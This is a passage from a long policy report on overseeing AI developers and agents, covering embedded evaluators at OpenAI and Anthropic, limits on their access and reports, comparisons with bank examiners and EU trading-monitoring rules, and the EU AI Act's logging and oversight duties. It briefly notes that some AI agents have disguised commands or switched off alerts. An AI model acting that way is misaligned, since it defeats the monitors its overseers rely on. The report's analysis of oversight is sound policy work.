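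Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

It is tempting to read a refusal as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that. Say an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and let q be the probability that this is true, judged by how reliable the engineer seems. Assume that OpenAI never attests to a false claim and refuses to attest to a true one with probability d. After a refusal, the probability that the engineer was right is

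qd / (qd + 1 − q)

If q is 80% and OpenAI refuses half of all true claims, a refused claim has a 67% chance of being true. If it refuses everything, the chance stays at 80%, because the refusal carries no information. So on these assumptions a refusal never makes the claim more likely to be true. The evidence for the claim was the engineer's statement, which the rule may keep from the reader.

A pattern of refusals is more informative than a single refusal. If OpenAI declined to attest to anything about how staff handled alerts, a reader should treat that subject as unexamined, whatever the report concludes about other subjects. The rule would also work better if OpenAI had to give its reason each time, since "this is false", "this is confidential" and "we can't verify this" mean different things. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of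 the facts. But Apollo could address that by labeling the statement unconfirmed and printing OpenAI's reply.

### Is Accenture independent of Anthropic?

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success beyond its fee for the evaluation. An unfavorable report by Faculty could harm a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell.

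In September, a group of evaluators set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. By that standard, Accenture looks like a poor choice, even if Faculty's staff do honest work. If Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators applies to Faculty, the problem is worse, because readers could not tell a favourable finding from an edited one.

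CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The company said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes how a pooled fund might work. Companies would contribute a small share of their capital spending, roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. This would remove the most obvious pressure on them, because they could publish a harsh report without losing a client.

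Evaluators also depend on developers for access, not only for money. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Even so, according to Reuters, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions with the concern that too uncomfortable a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. A pooled fund would not solve this problem unless developers also lost the power to refuse an assessor.

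Evaluators can also have business interests. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says the organization is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, and it offers a tool called Watcher that monitors coding agents. Apollo might gain customers by reporting that developers' built-in monitors were inadequate, or have reason to be lenient toward OpenAI if OpenAI became a customer. This doesn't show that Apollo's findings will be biased, but its reports should disclose these interests, as *Audit Cards* would require.

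### Access "like an employee's"

OpenAI's November terms do not match what Altman promised. Employees can normally read internal messages and talk to colleagues freely. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list.

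The missing messages matter for monitoring because an assessor would need the alerts and the conversations that followed to tell whether staff follow OpenAI's August rule of pausing when in doubt. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission given the mistake of June 27.

The approved list also prevents employees who are not on it from speaking to Apollo in confidence. If one of these engineers wanted to tell Apollo about an ignored alert, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing it. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever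 is right, an engineer who knew about the dismissals might well decide to say nothing.

OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the materials available to them, which supports her claim to some extent because a customer could obtain none of these.

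A narrow question with the right evidence also has advantages, since an assessor who checks four stated claims can say which of them failed, while one who can read everything may produce a vague report. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, in which outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

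Some coverage has been harsher than the terms justify. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, treats the word "collaboration" as evidence against independence, although an evaluator can hardly study a company's training runs without its cooperation. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, makes a more persuasive complaint. He says embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not just hired for a specific job. OpenAI's agreements are mostly for specific jobs. They are still worth having, but OpenAI should either say that they are limited in this way or widen them.

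### Leaks to rivals

The companies limit access mainly because they fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has spent months studying one company's training methods would still know them when working at the other. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

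Barring individual evaluators from working with more than one company seems sensible, because METR could send different people to each company and keep their notes apart. Barring whole organisations from doing so would severely limit audits, because the field is small and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Having a company observer present also protects secrets, but would probably stop staff from admitting mistakes. It would be better for the observer to supervise work with sensitive files but stay out of interviews.

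The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Astra's looped design, for example, may make a model's reasoning harder to follow, so a safety assessor needs to know about it, but a rival would like to know about it too. Letting the developer alone decide what to redact settles every such dispute in the developer's favour. A neutral person with access to the full report could decide instead, without publishing the secret.

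### Six people and a very large company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

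A rough calculation supports Krell. Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them, enough to read about 10,000 traces at 20 a day each if they did nothing else. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation alone involved tens of thousands of agents. A team of this size has to sample the traces or leave the reading to AI agents, which METR and Redwood found unreliable.

A small team can still do well if it picks its questions carefully. Two researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitor in three weeks because they examined how it worked instead of redoing its monitoring. Six people could test whether alerts reach the right staff, or insert harmful runs and count how many the monitor misses. But they could not certify that nothing bad happened in the traffic they did not read.

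### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners. In the United States, the largest banks have government examiners on site throughout the year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank employed around 260,000 people, or about one examiner for every 4,000 staff. By that ratio, six people in a company of a few thousand employees is not a small team, but headcount is a poor measure of work at an AI developer, where agents can produce far more activity than the staff do.

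The differences in legal power are much larger.

| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The developer |
| Who pays | The bank, through compulsory fees to the OCC | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors |
| Access | All the bank's affairs, by law, with power to question staff under oath | Whatever the agreement allows |
| What follows a bad finding | The regulator can order changes, impose fines or remove managers | The evaluator can publish, within the agreed limits |
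| Who reads the findings | The bank and its regulators; the reports are confidential | Potentially everybody |

The row on payment suggests that Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a worse problem than direct funding. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but they cannot choose a friendlier examiner or withhold the fee after a bad report.

Evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners in that the public sees more of their findings; most of what an examiner writes is never published. But redaction matters more in AI than in banking, because an examiner can enforce a finding that nobody else reads, while an evaluator can only enforce one through publicity. If a company removes a finding from an evaluator's report, it is no longer under pressure to fix the problem.

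Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough. OpenAI handled its June alert in much the same way, and a resident examiner at an AI company might make the same mistake. But the examiner could at least have ordered the test to stop, which METR could not do.

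### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. It encourages companies to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

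The accord extends the idea of outside assessment beyond the two companies that had already promised it, and executives who signed in public may find it embarrassing to do nothing. OpenAI has already cited the accord as a reason for its November agreements, although political pressure after the summer's incidents probably mattered too.

In other ways the accord is weaker than the promises made two weeks earlier. It does not specify how the reviews should work or require employee-level access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and he thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of the pledge. A company that prefers the weaker commitment can now cite an accord signed by the president.

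The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It gives assessors no right to enter a company, unlike the audit laws that some states have begun to pass. A signatory could hire a single firm for a week, choose what the firm saw, keep the report private and still claim to have complied.

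## Algorithmic trading: real-time monitoring that regulators already require

Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by computer on European stock exchanges to monitor their trading software live, raise alerts within seconds and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Regulators also receive detailed records of the trading every day, whether or not anything has gone wrong. By contrast, companies that signed the White House Accord can decide for themselves how closely to watch their agents.

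In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price and size of orders with little or no human involvement. Most of this software is far simpler than an AI agent and follows rules its programmers wrote. But it raised the same monitoring problem much earlier, because it spends real money faster than anyone can follow.

### Five seconds to raise an alert

The main EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"). While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading for signs of disorder, including trading by clients who use its connection to the market. When such a sign appears, the firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds. The firm must then act as soon as possible, withdrawing from the market if necessary, but the regulation sets no fixed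 deadline for this response.

RTS 6 combines live monitoring with faster and slower checks.

| Check | Timing | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade controls | Before an order reaches the market | Block orders that are too large or outside a price range, and cap the number of messages |
| Limit on repetition | After a set number of repeated executions | Disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on |
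| Real-time monitoring | Alert within five seconds | Helps staff spot trading that nobody expected |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | Alert by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of it if people do part of the work | Looks for suspicious patterns across orders and trades |
| Self-assessment | Every year | Reviews the algorithms and controls, and tests them at twice the peak volume of the past six months |

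The pre-trade controls are blocking checks, and they are quick because they only involve arithmetic. A price collar, for example, could block an order when

|p − r| / r > k

where p is the order's price, r is a reference price and k is the firm's limit. If a share trades at £10 and the limit is 5%, an order at £10.40 goes through and one at £11 does not. Staff can override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. A programmer using Claude Code, by contrast, can bypass the permission checks for a whole session.

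The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, as must a risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them. An outside company may provide this function. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the emergency stop or constant contact with someone who has that access. The regulator must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and firms must test their emergency contacts.

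The emergency stop, or "kill functionality", lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. The firm must therefore know which algorithm, and which trader or client, sent each order. The function cannot reverse a completed trade. Stopping an algorithm can also do damage, for example if it cancels a sale meant to balance a purchase, so RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

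The core of the standard seems to have changed little. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which drafted it, reviewed the EU's rules on algorithmic trading in 2021 and found no fundamental problems. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, publishes the UK text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). That text is marked as updated on 23 October 2025, but its article on testing methods still dates from 1 January 2021. The 2025 update probably just corrected cross-references, because the FCA moved related EU rules into its own handbook on the same day.

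### Brokers and exchanges run their own monitors

Many traders reach an exchange through a broker's connection. RTS 6 requires the broker to run its own checks on every client's orders, separate from the client's own, and only the broker may change the limits. The broker must also give each client a unique code and be able to cut off that client's orders. Exchanges also monitor trading live, and they have the same five seconds to raise an alert under a companion standard published on EUR-Lex.

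A faulty order may therefore have to pass checks run by three different companies. A client that sets its own limits too loosely cannot loosen the broker's. The three sets of checks may still miss some of the same problems, because they mainly cover prices, sizes and message counts, and an order that is normal on all of these can still be part of a fraud.

The separate records also make it easier to tell whether a monitor has missed any activity. A firm has to compare its own logs with those of its exchanges and brokers, so a trade missing from one set should show up as a mismatch. The outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's monitor had no second set of records to compare, which is one reason they could only estimate how much of the agents' traffic the monitor covered.

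### The American rules and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

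The rule leaves more to the broker's judgement than RTS 6 does. That makes it easier to apply to new technology, but it also means a broker may learn only after an accident that the SEC considers its controls unreasonable.

The SEC's other main reform was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in US shares and options. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to combine records from many sources. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single database that tracks each order from its creation, through any changes, until it is executed or cancelled.

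Brokers send their data by the following morning, so the SEC can use the Audit Trail to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one. The Audit Trail has also raised the privacy problem that Chan and his co-authors foresaw for agents' logs, since a database of everyone's trades is an attractive target for hackers. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors.

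UK regulators hold data on a similar scale. According to the FCA's *Composing the future*, a speech about its market oversight, the authority receives more than 8 billion transaction reports a year under one set of rules alone, plus 400 million order-book messages a day. An AI regulator, by contrast, would have to ask companies what their agents did the day before.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

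On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and the market access rule had applied to it for more than a year.

The mistake was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling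 even after those orders were complete.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. By contrast, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of June 27 before they let their agents continue.

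After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The screen they were watching raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

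In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning without owning them. Its trading also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

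When software trades this fast, even a prompt human response allows much larger losses than an automatic block. Knight added nearly $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second on average, so it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second and reached about $12 million by the time a five-second alert was due. If someone had stopped the router after two minutes, and losses had grown in proportion to time, Knight would have lost about $20 million. An automatic block at $2 million would have prevented nearly all the damage.

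Before the accident, Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the accident, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system without checking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

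Knight's case is evidence against the idea that companies will monitor well if they bear the cost of failure. Unlike OpenAI in the Medicare case, Knight suffered most of the damage itself. It had a strong financial reason to install a cheap automatic limit but did not, apparently because nobody had imagined this kind of failure. Rules that require specific controls, such as RTS 6, are useful because they apply even when a company has not foreseen the failure those controls would prevent.

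The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in October 2013, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably did more to warn other brokers than to punish Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant whom the SEC's staff did not object to, and give the consultant access to its files and employees. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight could not redact it first, as OpenAI may do with METR's reports.

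Specific rules have not ended such accidents either. In May 2022, with RTS 6 in force in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had shown him 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million. The blocks prevented much more harm than the warnings did, even though their limits were far too high.

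### AI agents in financial firms

An AI agent that chooses and places its own orders would presumably fall under RTS 6 like any other trading software. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that the financial system was likely to move towards agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. Most agents in finance do less than that for now. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The firms that responded may use more AI than the rest of the industry.

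For these other uses, the FCA relies on general rules and examples. On 19 October 2026, it published 20 short case studies of how firms use AI. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples cover tools that a firm builds, buys or uses as part of another product.

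Good practice includes continuous monitoring, clear routes for escalation, trained oversight staff and human review that is more than a formality. The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms had not updated their monitoring when their systems changed. Both problems resemble those at Knight.

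The examples are much weaker than RTS 6. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that they create no new regulatory expectations, and the published summaries mention no time limit for alerts. A bank would have to raise an alert within five seconds if its trading algorithm misbehaved, but it could set its own time limit for detecting that its account-opening agent was accepting forged passports. The difference is partly justified because a bad account takes longer to do damage than a runaway algorithm, but it is harder to justify for an agent that sends payments.

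In November the FCA became more specific about agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA said firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and which controls can manage the risks in real time and under stress. It also asked firms to work out how to recognise a customer's AI agent and whether to accept payments it instructs. Agent identifiers of the kind Chan and his co-authors proposed would help with this.

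Rusu also said that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near-miss reports could be especially valuable, because a report of Knight's $7.5 million error might have alerted other brokers as well as Knight.

### How much human involvement an agent has

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, has published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. A law firm's summary on Mondaq explains that supervisors should consider how complex a system is, how much human oversight it has and how much harm it could do to clients and markets. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

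- **human-in-control:** the system makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to use them
- **human-in-the-loop:** the system acts only if a person approves
- **human-on-the-loop:** the system acts unless a person disapproves
- **human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts without human involvement

The same system can fall into different categories of human oversight depending on whether the supervisor looks at individual actions or the whole system. Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have vetoed individual trades, but staff could have switched off the router. Humans were therefore out of the loop for each trade and, at best, on the loop for the system as a whole. A firm that describes its agent as "human-on-the-loop" should have to say what the human can stop and how quickly.

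IOSCO also warns that human overseers may rely too much on the system and may not understand some of what it does. IOSCO wants firms to consider whether overseers know enough to do the job. The risks it lists for agents include leaks of sensitive data, failures that spread between connected systems, and collusion with other software. An exchange or a regulator with several firms' records is best placed to spot collusion.

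### The FCA's own agent

The FCA also plans to use agents to supervise firms. In July 2026, the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned, reported on how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to the National Law Review (2026), one of its seven recommendations was that the FCA build and adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". The Review cautioned that the FCA would have to set its tolerances carefully so that closer monitoring did not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) adds that the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable would not change.

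The most relevant project is a "market first responder" agent for about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said only that the authority was exploring the idea. By October the FCA described the agent as in development. Some coverage says the agent "will supervise" these firms, which overstates how close it is to use.

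| Project | Status in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| FCA interface that lets firms' software read its rules | Launched in August 2026 |
| Bid-rigging detector at the Competition and Markets Authority, another UK regulator | Built, and scans public tender data |
| FCA agent for about 9,000 trading firms | In development |
| FCA tools to oversee about 60,000 firms for money laundering | In development; the firms come under the FCA in 2028 |
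| FCA framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability in finance | Planned, with industry, other regulators and AI labs |

The data for such an agent already exist, which gives the FCA a large advantage over any authority that wanted to supervise AI developers in the same way. Rathi has said the agent is meant to speed up monitoring for market abuse, using about a billion rows of data a day. It will need a low false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,000 firms each day, the FCA's staff would have 90 false leads to investigate, and they might soon stop acting on the alerts, just as Knight's staff did not act on their emails.

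The FCA would also have its own deployed agent to monitor. Transaction reports have a fixed format, so a fraudster has less room to plant instructions in them than in a utility bill. An agent that also read firms' letters and explanations would be more exposed to planted instructions. At first, the safest arrangement would be for the agent to choose which cases staff look at and for staff to handle any contact with firms.

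### What other agents could borrow

Much of RTS 6 concerns how a company organises its monitoring, and these parts could apply to almost any agent. The most obvious example is the emergency stop, which for the bank's account-opening agent would cancel queued actions, withdraw the agent's passwords and stop any sub-agents. The bank would need to know which agent is responsible for each action, just as a trading firm must know which algorithm sent each order. It would also have to practise using the emergency stop, because stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one.

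Independent monitoring staff would be just as useful at an AI developer. People who watch a training run can stop it at less risk to their careers if they do not report to the people who want it finished. The broker's role also suggests that the company or team whose agent is monitored should not be able to change the monitor's thresholds. A cloud platform's operator could set some limits that its customers cannot raise.

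Standard records are also worth copying, although this would take longer. Trading regulators can combine data from thousands of firms because the firms report the same facts in the same format, whereas agents have no common format for traces. A regulator could begin with a short record for each consequential action, giving the time, the agent, the person or company it acted for, the tool and the result. RTS 6's rule on software changes would be easier to adopt. It requires a firm to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it, and a deployer could do the same whenever it edits an agent's prompt.

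### Where the comparison breaks down

Numerical limits are much harder to transfer to AI agents. An order has a price, a size and a direction, so a program can check it against a limit. The bank could similarly cap how many accounts its agent opens in an hour or how much it pays out. But no numerical limit can distinguish a justified decision to accept an unusual address from a mistaken one. A person or another AI model has to judge the case, and both sometimes get it wrong.

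Checks that require judgement also take longer. A five-second limit is realistic for a check that compares two numbers, but OpenAI allows 30 minutes between a flag and an alert because its system may have to investigate hours of work. A law that imposed the five-second trading deadline on every agent would probably push companies towards crude checks that are fast enough to comply. Short deadlines would make more sense for actions with measurable limits, such as payments, and longer ones for the rest.

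Trading also passes through a small number of exchanges, which can monitor every order and refuse firms that break the rules. A general agent can send emails, edit code and visit websites without passing through any comparable checkpoint. Payment systems are the closest equivalent, which may be why the FCA is asking firms about agents' payments first.

RTS 6 also assumes that a firm can understand its software. A firm that buys a trading system remains fully responsible for it and must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of assumption fails for AI agents because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and much of the knowledge about the agent's weaknesses stays with the developer. They conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk,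 and that regulation should cover the companies that supply the AI as well as those that use it.

The second conclusion seems right, since a bank cannot document a model whose developer keeps the details secret. The first is slightly overstated. Reviewing Knight's accident could not recover the money, but it revealed cheap controls that other brokers could adopt. Reviewing an agent's failure can do the same if the records are good enough.

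The largest difference is that Power Peg did nothing to hide its trades, while some AI agents have disguised commands or switched off alerts. In this respect they are more like dishonest traders than trading software. At Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995, Nick Leeson hid enormous losses for years because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded it. RTS 6 requires firms to separate these jobs so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. A company makes the same mistake as Barings if it lets an agent write the only record of its own work.

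## The EU AI Act: logs, incident reports and powers to intervene

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, covers far more kinds of software than the EU's trading rules, but has no equivalent of their five-second limit for raising an alert. Its rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a system is for, while its rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, depend on how capable the model is. Both sets of rules are usually relevant to an agent, because it is a system that runs on a model, often one made by another company.

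The Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents still meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that operates with some autonomy and can influence physical or virtual environments.

### Is the bank's agent high-risk?

Nearly all of the Act's monitoring duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls in one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III. The listed uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy. Opening an account is not listed, and the Act leaves software that only confirms someone's identity or detects financial fraud off the list.

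These duties would therefore probably not apply to an agent that only checks passports and fills in the account records. If the agent also used the credit file to decide who gets an overdraft, it would be high-risk. The bank could make that change with one sentence in the prompt, so it would have to reconsider the agent's legal status whenever it edited the prompt.

If the agent does decide on overdrafts, the Act divides the duties between the system's provider and its deployer. A bank that buys a finished agent is the deployer and its supplier is the provider, but a bank that builds an agent for its own use on a rented model is both.

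### Logs, oversight and incident reports

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the agent so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | None |
| 14 | Provider | Design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively during use and stop it | None |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained staff with authority, monitor the agent, suspend it if it presents a risk, keep the logs | Logs for at least six months; immediate notice of a serious incident |
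| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the agent performs in use | None |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authority | 15 days at most, in some cases 10 or 2 |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial changes, and that support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A bank could therefore plausibly comply by logging each of its agent's tool calls but none of its reasoning, although an investigator would then find it harder to establish why the agent had refused a customer.

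Under Article 14, the people overseeing the agent must be able to detect anomalies, override a decision and interrupt the agent with a "stop" button or a similar control that leaves it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. These measures must match the agent's risks and level of autonomy.

Article 26 treats banks differently from most deployers. A bank fulfils its duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and it keeps the logs with the records that law already requires. This spares banks a second set of paperwork, but legislators wrote most of those rules before banks used AI agents.

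The provider must report an incident if the system directly or indirectly led to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

Near misses do not count, so a provider whose agent almost paid out a fraudster's overdraft would not have to report it. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the official text with the 2026 amendments, the 15 days start when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this could prevent the provider from rewriting the prompt or clearing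 the memory without telling the authorities first.

Under Article 73, providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance applies this exception to sectors such as critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It may well cover banks too, since EU financial law already requires them to report major IT incidents, generally within a day. If so, a bank would report a wave of fraud through forged passports to its supervisor under the financial rules, and Article 73 would apply only to cases such as an agent refusing overdrafts to one ethnic group.

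The authority for the bank's agent is normally the national financial supervisor. It can demand the documentation and logs, obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient, and order corrections or withdrawal. After receiving a report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the provider takes its full 15 days to report, the authority's deadline falls 22 days after someone noticed the incident. The bank should act much sooner, because a deployer with reason to think that its agent presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay.

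### Postponed to December 2027

None of these duties binds the bank yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in late July 2026, days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, the law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Annex III systems, including credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

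The postponed chapter contains Articles 12, 14 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they should start on the same dates. An agent already in use by then is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model would presumably count as such a change, but it is less clear whether a new prompt would. A bank therefore has some incentive to put its agent into service before the duties start.

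### Does the Act require live monitoring?

The Act requires the bank to be able to reconstruct what its agent did and to intervene. It does not expressly require live monitoring, and no article requires a blocking check or an alert within a given time. A bank that reviewed the logs each evening could comply if the provider's instructions allowed it.

There is a reasonable argument that Article 14 requires automated alerts for fast agents. The article requires oversight to be effective while the system is in use and to match the system's autonomy. Without software that raises alerts, an employee cannot detect anomalies in hundreds of applications an hour or know when to press a stop button. The argument is persuasive for an agent that sends payments, but weaker for one that opens accounts the bank can still freeze the next morning. Until a court or authority adopts it, a bank could dispute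 it in both cases.

Two kinds of document could turn the inference into a clear duty. The first is the provider's instructions, which deployers must follow when monitoring high-risk systems. A provider could require live alerts in its instructions, though it might lose customers to a provider that required less.

The other is a technical standard. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and that they aimed to finish the set of standards for the Act in the last quarter of 2026. A company that follows a recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so many companies would treat a time limit in the standard as binding.

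### Models with systemic risk

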